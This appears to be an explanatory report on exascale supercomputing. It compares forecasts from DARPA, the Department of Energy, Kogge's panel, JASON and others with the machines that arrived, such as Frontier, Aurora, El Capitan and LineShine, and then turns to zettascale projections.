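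## When was exascale promised, and when did it arrive?

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first exaflop machine on the TOP500. It entered the list on 30 May 2022 with 1.102 exaflop/s on Linpack. US planners had earlier aimed for 2015, then 2018, and several other countries had announced machines for 2020. Some of these dates were targets, others came from extending a trend, and the later ones were scheduled delivery dates for particular machines.

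### Targets of 2015 and 2018

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set the first target date for exascale, 2015. In 2007 it asked Peter Kogge what technology would be needed to build an exaflop machine by then. Writing in IEEE Spectrum (2011), Kogge noted that this schedule allowed half the time that the previous thousandfold step, from teraflops to petaflops, had taken. According to Richards and Campbell (2010), in *Extreme Scale Computing Studies*, DARPA wanted the same thousandfold gain at every scale, from equipment that fits in a vehicle to whole data centres. The agency already suspected that ordinary commercial progress would fall short, and wanted the study to identify the obstacles.

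Kogge's group did not expect an exascale machine in 2015. He later told OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that runs Frontier, that their best design for that year needed over three times the power allowed. Their 2008 report called current trends "insufficient" for exascale in the next five to ten years, according to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*. That period ran to 2018, the date that replaced 2015, so the report cast doubt on the later date too.

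That date soon became standard. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges*, a 2010 paper by staff of US national laboratories, specified a machine that would be delivered in 2018, cost less than $200 million and use less than 20 megawatts. *Exascale Research*, a 2011 white paper, reported that the Department of Energy had announced the same year and power limit as its goal, and that some people in the field doubted anyone could do it that decade.

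In September 2012, insideHPC's *The Exascale Timeframe* reported that the date had moved again. Technology companies were now showing 2020 in their presentations, and most speakers quickly added that 2022 was perhaps more realistic. The article described 2018 as a stretch goal that was chosen to rally the industry and that nobody had ever guaranteed. The 2010 paper supports this account, which could otherwise be read as an excuse made after the fact, because it adopted its three constraints only "for the purposes of discussion". The article settled on 2022, which turned out to be right.

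### How the trend gives 2018

The trend in supercomputer speeds also supported the 2018 date. Strohmaier and colleagues printed the Linpack score of the top machine on every November list from 1993. The top score rose from 0.12 teraflop/s in 1993 to 1,105 in 2008. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of those 16 scores gives growth by a factor of 1.89 a year, or a thousandfold in 10.8 years. The line reaches one exaflop/s in September 2019.

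The trend line reaches an exaflop/s in 2018 only if it is drawn along the top of the points instead of through the middle. IBM's BlueGene/L in 2005 scored furthest above the fitted line, at 1.9 times the line's value, and a parallel line through that point reaches an exaflop/s in September 2018. Kogge and Dally used this kind of curve, which follows the record-setting machines, and concluded that Frontier came four years after the trend and seven years after DARPA's goal. Frontier was less than three years late relative to the line through the middle.

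A cruder method extrapolates from the round numbers alone. The first teraflop/s machine appeared on the list in 1997 and the first petaflop/s machine in 2008, so another eleven-year step would end in 2019. *Exascale Computing*, a talk by Borkar (2013), marked the successive thousandfold steps as 12, 11 and 10 years long. A ten-year step from 2008 would end in 2018, but that assumes progress keeps speeding up.

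The table compares the leading machine with the line fitted to the years 1993 to 2008.

| List | Leading machine | Linpack (petaflop/s) | Fitted line (petaflop/s) | Machine relative to line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2002 | Earth Simulator (Japan) | 0.036 | 0.022 | 1.6 |
| Nov 2008 | Roadrunner (US) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Nov 2010 | Tianhe-1A (China) | 2.6 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Nov 2013 | Tianhe-2 (China) | 33.9 | 24.6 | 1.4 |
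| Nov 2015 | Tianhe-2 | 33.9 | 88 | 0.4 |
| June 2018 | Summit (US) | 122 | 460 | 0.3 |
| June 2022 | Frontier (US) | 1,102 | 5,900 | 0.2 |
| Nov 2026 | LineShine (China) | 2,198 | 98,000 | 0.02 |

Between 1993 and 2008 the top-ranked system was always within a factor of two of the trend line, and it still was in November 2014. At the end of 2013 the forecast looked slightly cautious. Refitting the line with five more years of data gives growth by a factor of 1.91 a year and an exaflop/s in June 2019. The top system did not fall clearly outside its usual range until 2015, when Tianhe-2 had been in first place for more than two years.

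In June 2018 Summit led the TOP500 list with 122.3 petaflop/s (Strohmaier, 2018, *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List*). The combined speed of all 500 machines was then 1.22 exaflop/s, according to the trade news site The Next Platform. It had been 0.75 exaflop/s a year earlier, so the whole list passed one exaflop/s at about the time when a single machine would have done so if the trend had continued.

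### The break in 2013

Performance growth slowed earlier in the rest of the TOP500 list. Growth of the slowest machine dropped in 2008. The average machine kept to the old rate until 2013 and then also slowed, to a factor of about 1.55 a year, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2015).

The five-year gap probably has to do with the largest machines, which dominate the average. In June 2021 the top ten accounted for 38% of the list's total speed, according to slides by Jack Dongarra, one of the list's editors (Dongarra (2021), in *HPC*). A few governments that kept buying giant machines could therefore keep the average growing at its old rate after most other buyers had slowed down.

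Growth slowed visibly once the big purchases paused. Total speed rose 24%, from 250 petaflop/s in November 2013 to 309 a year later, and then 36%, to 420 in November 2015. It had previously grown about 90% a year. Hemsoth (2014) joked in *Why the TOP500 Standstill Won't Last Forever* that many readers of the November 2014 list had probably checked that it wasn't the June one.

Strohmaier and colleagues traced the slower growth mainly to the number of processors per machine, but they did not explain why buyers stopped adding processors. Power is a likely reason, at least for the fastest machines. Tianhe-2 drew 17.8 megawatts, close to the 20 megawatts that US planners had allowed for a machine thirty times as fast.

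Owners also kept their machines longer. Until 2012, the average machine on the TOP500 list had been installed for only 1.26 years. In November 2015, six of the top ten dated from 2011 or 2012, an age that TOP500 called "unprecedented". Only 132 machines had dropped off since the previous list, well below the earlier average.

Ageing slows the list's growth only while the average age of its machines is rising. If every owner keeps a machine one year longer, the list falls one year behind where it would have been and then grows as fast as before. Ageing therefore helps explain the weak years just after 2013, but it can't explain a decade of slower growth unless machines keep getting older.

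In 2015 Strohmaier and colleagues expected the slower growth to last through the next decade. They did not derive a date for an exaflop machine from this, but at a growth factor of 1.55 a year, going from Tianhe-2's speed to an exaflop/s takes 7.7 years. That gives early 2021 if counted from June 2013, when Tianhe-2 entered the list, or summer 2023 if counted from November 2015, when it was still the fastest machine. Frontier arrived between those two dates.

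### What the national programmes planned

In October 2015 the Department of Energy expected its exascale machine "sometime in the 202X timeframe", according to R&D World's *Three Scenarios for the Evolution of Exascale Computing* (2015). The following year The Next Platform's *Exascale Might Prove To Be More Than A Grand Challenge* gave 2023 as the date for an American machine. In December 2016 the department's Exascale Computing Project moved the date up, planning to install a first system in 2021 and accept it nine months later, according to Bio-IT World's *First US Exascale Supercomputer Now On Track for 2021* (2016).

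This schedule held up well. Oak Ridge was installing Frontier in 2021, and the machine passed an exaflop/s in May 2022. SiliconANGLE (2019) had reported a planned speed of 1.5 exaflop/s. Frontier's theoretical peak is higher than that, but the machine has never reached 1.5 exaflop/s on Linpack. The Frontier contract was worth over $600 million, three times the ceiling in the 2010 paper.

The American delay had organisational as well as technical causes. OLCF describes several false starts, in which national laboratories formed exascale alliances and then scrapped them in favour of a single group of seven. The Department of Energy began paying chip makers for exascale research in 2012 and launched the Exascale Computing Project in 2016. It committed up to $1.8 billion for new exascale machines in 2018, the year it had once hoped to have one running, so better chips alone could not have met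 that date.

The Aurora project, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, had more serious problems. The original plan was for a 180-petaflop/s machine in 2018, built from Intel's Knights Hill processors. Intel cancelled that chip in 2017, and the department re-planned Aurora as an exaflop machine for 2021. Intel then had trouble manufacturing the replacement chip. Aurora first appeared on the list in November 2023, with only part of the machine running, and passed an exaflop/s in May 2024.

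Japan's planned exascale machine was called Post-K because it was to succeed a computer called K. RIKEN, a research institute, and Fujitsu planned to have it running in the second quarter of 2020. In 2016 sources at RIKEN told The Next Platform that problems with the processor design would delay it by one or two years. The machine, renamed Fugaku, topped the TOP500 list in June 2020, in line with the original schedule, but its best Linpack score is 442 petaflop/s, less than half an exaflop/s.

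In 2016, China was developing three competing designs and aimed to have an exascale machine by 2020. In France, the computer maker Atos had agreed to build one for the atomic energy agency CEA, also by 2020. *EXA-DUNE* (Bastian, Altenbernd and colleagues, 2019) still gave 2020 for China, along with 2021 for the US and 2023 for Europe. In September 2021, Dongarra told a Russian conference that the stated dates were now 2021 for China and 2021 or 2022 for the US.

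The table puts the promises in order. Its outcomes count machines on the TOP500 unless it states otherwise.

| Stated | Source | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | DARPA, from Richards and Campbell | 2015 | Frontier, 2022: 7 years late |
| 2010 | *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* | 2018 | 4 years late |
| 2011 | Department of Energy, from *Exascale Research* | 2018 | 4 years late |
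| 2012 | insideHPC | 2020, more realistically 2022 | 2022 was right |
| 2014 | Japan, from The Next Platform | Post-K in 2020 | On time, at 0.44 exaflop/s |
| 2015 | Department of Energy, from R&D World | The 2020s | Right |
| 2016 | US, from The Next Platform | 2023 | Frontier came a year early |
| 2016 | China, from The Next Platform | 2020 | Unlisted machines reported in 2021; first listed in 2026 |
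| 2016 | France, from The Next Platform | 2020 | No French machine by November 2026 |
| 2016 | Exascale Computing Project, from Bio-IT World | Installed 2021, accepted nine months later | Frontier, about right |
| 2017 | Department of Energy | Aurora in 2021 | May 2024: 3 years late |
| 2019 | Europe, from Bastian and colleagues | 2023 | JUPITER, November 2025: 2 years late |

US forecasts became much more accurate once there was a funded project behind them. Elsewhere, having a schedule did not ensure on-time delivery, and even in the US, Aurora slipped by three years.

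### The machines that arrived

Five machines on the TOP500 have reached an exaflop/s on Linpack. The table gives each machine's score and power draw on the first list where it reached that speed, and its score in November 2026.

| Machine | Site | Date | Score (exaflop/s) | Power (MW) | Nov 2026 (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, US | May 2022 | 1.102 | 21 | 1.353 |
| Aurora | Argonne, US | May 2024 | 1.012 | 39 | 1.012 |
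| El Capitan | Livermore, US | November 2024 | 1.742 | 29 | 1.809 |
| JUPITER Booster | Jülich, Germany | November 2025 | 1.000 | 16 | 1.000 |
| LineShine | Shenzhen, China | June 2026 | 2.198 | 42 | 2.198 |

Frontier was the only exaflop machine on the TOP500 list for two years. El Capitan entered the list in first place, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2024). TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists JUPITER as the first exaflop machine outside the US. A new measurement raised JUPITER's score to 1.000 exaflop/s, from 0.793 in June 2025.

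LineShine, the fastest system on the TOP500 list, is twice as fast as Frontier was four years earlier. Speed at the top of the list therefore grew about 19% a year, compared with 89% before 2008. LineShine also draws twice as much power as Frontier did, so all of the gain came from building a bigger machine. According to TOP500 (2026), the ten leading systems did not change between June and November 2026.

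### What counts as the first exaflop machine

Frontier was the first exaflop machine that anyone submitted to the TOP500, but China probably had one earlier. In October 2021 the trade press reported that two Chinese machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, had passed an exaflop/s on Linpack that spring. Neither has appeared on the list. Some published evidence supports the OceanLight report, since a Chinese team won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize for a simulation that ran on the machine at 1.2 exaflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic. A 32-bit result does not prove a 64-bit Linpack score, but it requires a machine of roughly exascale size. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) treated it as known that China had several exascale-class systems.

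If the reports are right, exascale arrived in the spring of 2021, six years after DARPA's goal and about three years after the 2018 target. China would then have missed its own 2020 target by only a few months.

Counting lower-precision arithmetic makes the arrival date even earlier. Summit's processors could do 16-bit arithmetic much faster than 64-bit, so Dongarra gives the machine a peak of 3.3 exaflop/s at 16-bit precision and 0.2 exaflop/s at 64-bit. Summit started work in 2018, so by this standard exascale arrived in the year set by the stretch goal.

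That figure is only a theoretical peak, but a measured one followed in 2020, when Fugaku passed an exaflop/s on HPL-AI, the benchmark since renamed HPL-MxP. The test works as follows:

1. The machine generates a large system of equations and stores the matrix in 16-bit numbers.
2. It solves the system by elimination in this short format, which takes nearly all of the arithmetic and gives a rough answer.
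3. It improves the answer in up to 50 rounds of correction, until the answer is as accurate as a 64-bit solution.
4. The score is the standard Linpack operation count divided by the total time.

The answer is as accurate as Linpack's, so the test fairly measures how fast a machine solves such equations, but it is a poor predictor of speed on programs that need 64-bit numbers throughout. By June 2021 Fugaku had reached 2.0 exaflop/s on the test, 4.5 times its Linpack score, and Summit had reached 1.15 exaflop/s, nearly eight times its Linpack score.

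The gap has widened since then. In November 2025 TOP500 listed CHIE-4, a machine at the Japanese company SoftBank, at 3.3 exaflop/s on the mixed-precision test. TOP500 later reported that this was 24.4 times the machine's ordinary Linpack score, which is therefore about 0.14 exaflop/s. Comparing the 3.3 with LineShine's 2.2 would wrongly rank CHIE-4 as the faster machine.

According to Kogge and Dally, DARPA's original goal was a thousand times the overall capability of a petascale machine, including memory, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth. They judged that Frontier met this goal for programs that mostly do arithmetic but not for those that depend on memory. Exascale has still not arrived for memory-dependent programs, since even the best score on the HPCG benchmark is only about a fiftieth of an exaflop/s.

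## How good were the engineering estimates of an exaflop machine?

Peter Kogge's 2008 study for DARPA estimated that an exaflop machine built with 2015 technology would draw at least 67 megawatts, which was over the 20-megawatt limit. The study was right that 2015 was too early. Summit matched the energy efficiency of the study's best design in 2018, about three years late, and Frontier met the limit in 2022. A more detailed estimate that Kogge made soon after the study was several times too high.

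### Where the 20-megawatt limit came from

Kogge's panel made bottom-up estimates by designing future machines on paper from projected components and adding up the power. Its members included Bill Dally, then at Stanford, and Shekhar Borkar, who had calculated at Intel in 1999 that processors were heading for thousands of watts.

DARPA wanted a machine that fitted into 500 racks and drew no more than 20 megawatts. The power limit came from a budget rule, according to *Frontier* (2023), a paper on the design of the Frontier supercomputer. A supercomputer cost about $100 million and lasted five years, or $20 million a year. The Department of Energy estimated that a megawatt cost about $1 million a year, so above 20 megawatts an owner would pay more for electricity than for the computer.

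Dividing 20 megawatts by 10^18 operations per second gives 20 picojoules per operation, or 50 GF/W. Each picojoule per operation adds one megawatt to the power an exaflop machine draws.

Kogge (2011), in *The Tops in Flops*, wrote that the arithmetic circuits of the time used about 70 picojoules per operation, and that engineers could probably cut this to between 5 and 10 within a decade. Moving data took more energy. An operation takes in two 64-bit numbers and produces a third, so the machine has to move nearly 200 bits, often several times. Kogge also scaled up Blue Waters, a 10-petaflop/s computer then under construction that would draw 15 megawatts. A hundred of them, enough for an exaflop/s, would have needed 1.5 gigawatts, the output of a large nuclear power plant.

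### The most aggressive design

The panel concluded that improving existing designs would not be enough, so Dally, working largely alone, designed a chip from scratch. It would run at 0.5 volts, about half the usual supply voltage. This saves three quarters of the switching energy but makes the circuits slower and more prone to errors.

Dally's machine had the following parts:

- Each chip has 742 simple cores running at 1.5 GHz. Each core has four arithmetic units that complete one operation per cycle, so the chip reaches 742 × 4 × 1.5 billion, or about 4.5 teraflop/s.
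- Sixteen memory chips of one gigabyte each sit directly beside the processor. Together they and the processor draw 150 watts.
- A board holds 12 of these modules and a cabinet holds 32 boards.
- The whole machine has 583 cabinets, with about 224,000 processor chips and 166 million cores.

At full speed, the machine would draw 67 megawatts to deliver one exaflop/s, or 14.9 GF/W. The processors and their memory would use about 34 megawatts of that, and everything else, including the network that connects the 224,000 chips, would use the other half.

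Even the estimate of 67 megawatts was optimistic. The panel assumed that only one memory fetch in 12 would go to the memory chips beside the processor, and only one in 40 to another module. Kogge wrote that real programs always do worse. According to *Exascale Research*, the design also had no error correction in its memory and would have been interrupted every 40 minutes.

The low voltage was another risky assumption. Kogge and Resnick (2013), in *Yearly Update*, recalculated the power of a similar core for a later study and got 261 milliwatts at 0.6 volts and 587 milliwatts at 0.9 volts, the voltage that the ITRS expected for that process generation.

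### The higher estimates

The panel also worked out what would happen if designers simply kept improving the machines they had. All its designs together, including Dally's, came to between 68 and 155 megawatts per exaflop/s by the count in *Frontier*. (The lower figure is Dally's 67, rounded differently.)

For the evolutionary designs, the panel started from Red Storm, a 2006 machine with dual-core AMD processors. They kept each core as it was and added more cores as fast as the ITRS expected transistors to shrink. The power of the memory and the network was harder to estimate, so they calculated it in two ways. In the optimistic model, they held the power of each memory chip and network router constant, even if it had to deliver more data. In the pessimistic model, they assumed that moving a bit would always take as much energy as it did at the start.

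Kogge and Resnick checked these models against the machines that appeared between 2008 and 2012. Every machine's energy per operation fell between the two bounds. That is a reasonable result for a five-year forecast, although a range is much easier to predict correctly than a single value.

Kogge then analysed Dally's design in more detail, following the data through a Linpack run on a projected 2018 processor. *Exascale Research*, which Kogge co-wrote, reports 10 picojoules per operation for the arithmetic and 475 for fetching and moving the data, which adds up to about 485 megawatts for an exaflop machine. The white paper puts the figure at more than 400 megawatts, and Kogge's magazine article at about 500. Kogge concluded in the article that an exaflop machine might not be possible "anytime in the foreseeable future".

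### What Summit and Frontier achieved

Summit, which Oak Ridge began operating in 2018, reached 14.7 GF/W on Linpack. After some tuning it scored 149 petaflop/s, so an exaflop machine would have needed 6.7 Summits. Kogge and Dally calculated that this machine would have drawn about 67 megawatts, the same as the 2008 design.

The match is partly luck, because the design's 14.9 GF/W assumed every arithmetic unit was always busy, while the 14.7 GF/W was measured. At theoretical peak speed, Summit reached about 20 GF/W, a third better than the design. Dally's figure was therefore at most three years too early.

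Frontier reached 52.2 GF/W in 2022, or 19 picojoules per operation. The table compares the estimates with real machines, scaled to one exaflop/s.

| Estimate or machine | Year of the technology | Megawatts per exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's limit | 2015 | 20 |
| Dally's design | 2015 | 67 |
| Highest of the panel's designs | 2015 | 155 |
| Kogge's later analysis | 2018 | about 485 |
| Tianhe-2, measured | 2013 | 525 |
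| Summit, measured | 2018 | 68 |
| Frontier, measured | 2022 | 19 |

Kogge's later analysis was more careful than the first estimate, but its figure was seven times too high for 2018. It was probably a fair estimate of what Dally's machine would have used, but nobody built that machine. The designers of Summit and Frontier found ways to move much less data between chips.

### Physics or money?

In 2015, technology was the main obstacle to building an exaflop machine. One as efficient as Tianhe-2, still the fastest computer that year, would have needed 525 megawatts. At $1 million a year per megawatt, its electricity would have cost over half a billion dollars a year.

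By 2018 the obstacle to an exaflop machine was mostly money. JASON's *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013), a review by a group of scientists that advises the US government, put the Department of Energy's typical spending on a top machine at $100 million to $200 million. At that price, 6.7 Summits would have cost $0.7 billion to $1.3 billion, plus about $335 million for five years of electricity. The United States could probably have had an exaflop machine four years sooner for roughly twice Frontier's $600 million contract.

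The number of nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer) would not by itself have ruled out such a machine. It would have had about 31,000, and Japan's Fugaku has more than 150,000. Finding a building with enough power would have been harder. Loh, Schulte and colleagues recalled in *A Research Retrospective on the AMD Exascale Computing Journey* that few computing centres could supply even tens of megawatts, and that upgrading one was expensive.

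Some people had said early on that the date depended on the price. In slides from 2007, Simon, a supercomputing specialist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimated that a machine with a peak speed of one exaflop/s would cost about $750 million in 2016. Five copies of the Summit supercomputer would have reached that peak speed in 2018, for $0.5 billion to $1 billion at JASON's prices. Simon's cost estimate was therefore about right, but his date was about two years too early.

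*Exascale Research* argued that waiting would deprive scientists of years of useful results, and that a later machine would not be much cheaper because chip progress was about to level off. Energy per operation fell 3.6-fold between Summit and Frontier, so the second argument proved wrong for that period. JASON, by contrast, saw no significant harm to national security if the department missed 2020, and recommended research and smaller, better-balanced machines instead of a fixed date.

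Owners have since relaxed the limit, and both Aurora and LineShine draw about 40 megawatts.

### What the panel got right and wrong

In 2022 Kogge and Dally listed what their study had got right and what it had missed. They were judging their own work, but their list of misses is long and specific.

The panel correctly expected that chips would still use ordinary silicon transistors and that clock speeds would stay flat. It also foresaw processors with many simple cores, memory stacked close to the processor, and machines that carry out nearly a billion operations at once. Its most important correct prediction was that moving data would use more energy than arithmetic.

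The largest error was in the type of processor. Every core in Dally's design was the same, while Summit and Frontier combine ordinary processors with accelerators, chips derived from graphics processors that do nearly all the arithmetic. An accelerator applies each instruction to many numbers at once. Fetching and decoding an instruction takes about the same energy however many numbers it applies to, so applying it to more numbers reduces the energy per operation. Dally's cores had only four arithmetic units each, and Kogge and Dally concluded that the design "didn't go far enough".

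The panel also underestimated how much heat cooling systems could remove. In Dally's design, each module drew 150 watts and each cabinet up to 120 kilowatts. Engineers have since learned to cool 500-watt chips with water, and a Frontier cabinet can draw 400 kilowatts. Frontier therefore needs 9,408 nodes in 74 cabinets, while Dally's design needed 224,000 nodes in 583 cabinets.

Fewer, larger nodes save energy on Linpack because they exchange less data. Linpack's arithmetic grows faster than its data, so the traffic between nodes per operation is inversely proportional to the square root of each node's memory. A Frontier node has 512 gigabytes of stacked memory, 32 times as much as one of Dally's modules, which should cut the traffic per operation to about a sixth.

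The most alarming prediction that did not come true was that an exascale machine might fail too often to finish a long simulation. Such simulations regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of their data from which they can restart after a failure. Al Geist, Oak Ridge's chief technology officer for exascale, recalled in OLCF's *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021) that, based on 2009 error rates, an exascale machine might fail before it could finish saving one.

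JASON's calculation shows how such estimates were made. JASON assumed that failures rise in proportion to the number of processor sockets, that a petascale machine runs for 64 hours between interruptions, and that the number of cores per processor would grow 64-fold between 2008 and 2020. A machine a thousand times as fast would then need about 16 times as many sockets and would fail every four hours. If memory chips caused the failures, the same method gave one hour between failures.

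Frontier improved on this in two ways. It has about 47,000 processors and accelerators, fewer than half the minimum of 100,000 that JASON expected, because each accelerator does so much more work. Each node also has its own fast storage, as JASON had suggested, and saving a checkpoint to this flash storage takes seconds instead of minutes. According to OLCF, failures did become more frequent, but the time between them is still much longer than a checkpoint takes.

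Programmers didn't have to manage a billion threads either. Each accelerator runs between 1,000 and 10,000 operations in parallel by itself, so programmers mostly have to divide the work among accelerators. Geist later told OLCF that reaching exascale had taken "very incremental steps" and none of the exotic technology that the 2008 report described.

### JASON's forecast

JASON thought it likely that a machine with a peak speed of one exaflop/s could be built within 20 megawatts in 6 to 10 years, between 2019 and 2023. Frontier arrived within those years. JASON also warned that such a machine would have too little memory and bandwidth for many of the department's programs, which proved correct.

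Its detailed projections were less consistent. One of its charts suggested that machines might not reach 20 picojoules per operation until 2024, even with accelerators. A 64-bit operation was projected to take 4 picojoules by 2020, but Kogge and Dally still put it at about 10 in 2022. JASON's projection for memory was better. It expected the energy of fetching a 64-bit number to fall from 1,200 picojoules to 320, and stacked memory now takes about 250.

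JASON also calculated that a machine with enough arithmetic units for an exaflop/s but no memory would have drawn about 25 megawatts with 2013 technology. That is close to the power limit, which shows how much of the problem was memory.

### AMD's changing plans

The chip maker AMD designed Frontier's processors, and Loh and colleagues described how the company's plans changed over a decade. In 2011, the Department of Energy asked companies how to build an exascale machine by 2019 or 2020. It wanted an exaflop/s on Linpack and 300 petaflop/s on less regular programs, using no more than 20 megawatts.

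AMD's first plan, from 2012, was for a single package that would deliver 12 teraflop/s. It stacked an ordinary processor on three layers of accelerators, with optical links and a second, slower type of memory that kept its data without power. An exaflop machine would have needed at least 83,334 packages, and probably over 100,000 in practice, which left at most 200 watts for each.

The engineers revised the plan about every two years:

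- In 2014 they dropped the second type of memory. The department's programmers had tried to pick out the data that most needed fast memory, and had often chosen badly. The new plan put 16 layers of memory on top of the accelerators, which would have trapped their heat.
- In 2016 they went back to eight layers, but still stacked memory on accelerators on another active chip. This was too complicated to manufacture in time.
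- In 2018 they moved to a larger package and laid the main chips side by side.

For Frontier, AMD put the processor and the accelerators in separate packages. Each accelerator reaches 47.9 teraflop/s, four times as much as the whole package of 2012. AMD had been right from the start about accelerators and stacked memory, but it had underestimated progress in manufacturing. It expected 10 nm chips, but Frontier's accelerators use 6 nm. It was too optimistic about nearly everything that required a new way of assembling chips, though some of those ideas worked later. AMD's chips for El Capitan combine processor and accelerators in one stacked package.

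The department paid six companies, including AMD, more than $300 million over eight years to make chips more efficient and reliable. OLCF credits this programme with meeting the 20-megawatt goal. OLCF and AMD both benefited from the money, so they are not neutral judges, and commercial demand probably also helped a lot. Geist recalled that Oak Ridge learned about the special AI units Nvidia had built into its accelerators only when it announced Summit.

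### Simon's wagers

Horst Simon, by then deputy director of the Berkeley laboratory and an editor of the TOP500, argued in talks in May 2013 that the world needed exascale computing and would not get it by 2020. In TOP500's *"No Exascale for You!" An Interview with Berkeley Lab's Horst Simon*, he described betting Thomas Lippert, head of the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany, $2,000 that no machine would lead the TOP500 with more than an exaflop/s on Linpack by November 2019.

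Simon won the bet easily. Summit led the November 2019 TOP500 list with 149 petaflop/s, about a seventh of an exaflop/s. Even the unlisted Chinese machines of 2021 would have come too late for Lippert to win.

He mainly argued that people were extrapolating the TOP500's straight-line trend through a change in technology that would break it. He also thought Congress was not providing enough money. Both points were sound, but some of his technical arguments were weaker.

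Simon said that the most efficient systems needed one to two megawatts per petaflop/s, so an exaflop machine would need at least a gigawatt. By JASON's figures, a BlueGene computer at Livermore needed half a megawatt per petaflop/s (8 megawatts for 16 petaflop/s). Simon also thought that the switch to accelerators and simpler cores had been a one-time gain, and that without new technology there was "no more magic". Kogge and Resnick saw a similar pattern in their data that year. But efficiency rose from 2 GF/W on the BlueGene machine to 52 on Frontier, a 26-fold gain in nine years. In 2014, Villa, Johnson and colleagues at Nvidia had estimated that an exaflop machine by 2020 required a gain of more than 20-fold, which came two years late.

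Simon expected a Linpack run on an exascale machine to take five to six days, too long for most computing centres. Frontier's memory size suggests a much shorter run. A matrix that fills its 4.8 petabytes of stacked memory has about 24.5 million rows, and solving it takes about 10^22 operations, or two and a half hours at 1.1 exaflop/s. The run is short because Frontier has little memory for its speed, which Simon had named as a separate problem.

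He also offered to bet that all ten of the fastest machines would use accelerators by 2015. He would have lost, because in November 2015 only four did: Tianhe-2, Titan, Piz Daint and Stampede. Three of the other six were older machines, but the remaining three were new and used ordinary Intel processors.

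## What has been forecast beyond exascale?

A zettaflop/s is a thousand exaflop/s. Specialists were designing zettaflop machines on paper in 2005, three years before the first petaflop machine. Intel later set a target of 2027 for reaching a zettaflop/s, while Chinese researchers and AMD both forecast about 2035. In November 2026 LineShine, the fastest machine on the TOP500, was still about 450 times slower than a zettaflop/s.

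### Designs without a date

Frank (2004), in *Reversible Computing*, estimated that a floating-point operation takes about 100,000 switches of a logic circuit at 0.1 femtojoules each, or 10 picojoules in total. At that rate, a zettaflop machine would draw at least 10 gigawatts, roughly Norway's electricity consumption. This was optimistic, because in 2011 Kogge still put real arithmetic circuits at about 70 picojoules per operation.

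Erik DeBenedictis of Sandia National Laboratories approached the problem from the other end, by asking how fast a $100 million machine could ever become. In *Reversible Logic for Supercomputing*, DeBenedictis started from Red Storm, a machine that drew 2 megawatts and put 750 kilowatts of that into its processors, and then worked down from a law of physics:

- Erasing one bit gives off a minimum amount of heat, known as Landauer's limit. With 750 kilowatts, a machine can do at most 2 × 10^26 logic operations per second.
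- A 64-bit arithmetic operation takes about 20,000 logic operations, which leaves 10 zettaflop/s.
- Imperfect manufacturing cuts that by a factor of 4, to 2.5 zettaflop/s.
- Each signal needs about 100 times the minimum energy, or thermal noise would cause errors. That leaves 25 exaflop/s.
- Ordinary processors spend only about 1% of their power on arithmetic, so a machine built from them would reach 200 petaflop/s.

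DeBenedictis also scaled up from Red Storm's 40 teraflop/s, using the ITRS forecasts and a guess about what would follow them, and got 32 petaflop/s. His estimate was therefore 32 to 200 petaflop/s for ordinary processors and 4 to 25 exaflop/s for special-purpose chips. The forecast has held up well, since 2 megawatts at Frontier's efficiency would give about 100 petaflop/s. However, Frontier uses accelerators, which fall somewhere between these two types.

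Climate modellers estimated that they would need a zettaflop/s (1,000 exaflop/s) for finer grids, added chemistry and longer runs. DeBenedictis proposed reaching it with reversible logic, which avoids erasing bits and so can in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit. One design, in *Petaflops, Exaflops, and Zettaflops for Science and Defense* (2005), had 211,000 chips made of molecular switches and would have run at 768 exaflop/s on 3.3 megawatts, including refrigeration. DeBenedictis gave no date for it and acknowledged that nobody had yet measured a device operating below the limit. No supercomputer uses reversible logic today.

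The workshop on such machines that DeBenedictis helped to run in October 2005 deliberately had "no numerical target". *Summary Findings of the Workshop on the Frontiers of Extreme Computing* (Sterling, DeBenedictis and Bailey, 2005) reports that participants named power as the most severe problem but still expected clock speeds to rise by 17% a year for at least five more years. Intel had given up on a 4 GHz Pentium 4 a year earlier. One speaker, Burger (2005), sketched a 2-teraflop/s chip for 2012 that would run at 8 GHz in *Scaling to the End of Silicon*. Nvidia's best accelerator of 2012 reached 1.3 teraflop/s at 0.7 GHz, so Burger was roughly right about performance but wrong about how chip makers would achieve it.

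A month later Kogge, DeBenedictis and David Keyes taught a tutorial in which participants projected a $10 million supercomputer for 2016. The outline of *Issues for the Future of Supercomputing* (2005) lists total power as "off track" and notes "some hint of clock rate problems", the trends that ended up mattering most.

### A Chinese forecast for 2035

The first forecast with a date and a power figure came from China's National University of Defense Technology, which built the Tianhe machines. In *Moving from exascale to zettascale computing*, Liao, Lu and colleagues (2018) expected 2 to 3 exaflop/s by 2025, 50 to 80 by 2030 and one zettaflop/s by the end of 2035. They meant peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic, at about 100 megawatts.

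The forecast for the first milestone was right, since El Capitan has a peak of 2.8 exaflop/s. Reaching the second requires speed to grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year from 2025 to 2030. Speed grew at that rate before 2013, but Liao and colleagues themselves noted that growth slowed that year.

The power figure is harder to defend. A zettaflop/s on 100 megawatts requires 10,000 GF/W, or 0.1 picojoules per operation, and El Capitan reaches about 95 GF/W at peak. Liao and colleagues expected about 800 GF/W in the 2020s, so they needed a further 12-fold gain between 2030 and 2035. They thought traditional transistor shrinking might end after three or four more generations, and hoped that optical, quantum and other unconventional devices would provide the remaining gain. None of the exascale machines gets its speed from such devices.

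### Intel's 2027

In October 2021 Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, who had forecast 20 to 30 GHz processors twenty years earlier, told The Next Platform that Intel would reach zettascale in 2027. This was an extreme target. Intel (2021) noted that the step from petascale to exascale had taken over 12 years and said it had "challenged itself" to complete the next one in five.

The Next Platform calculated that a zettaflop version of Aurora, then under construction, would have 3.7 million nodes and draw 24.7 gigawatts. If Intel doubled each node's performance every year for five years without increasing its power draw, the machine would draw 772 megawatts.

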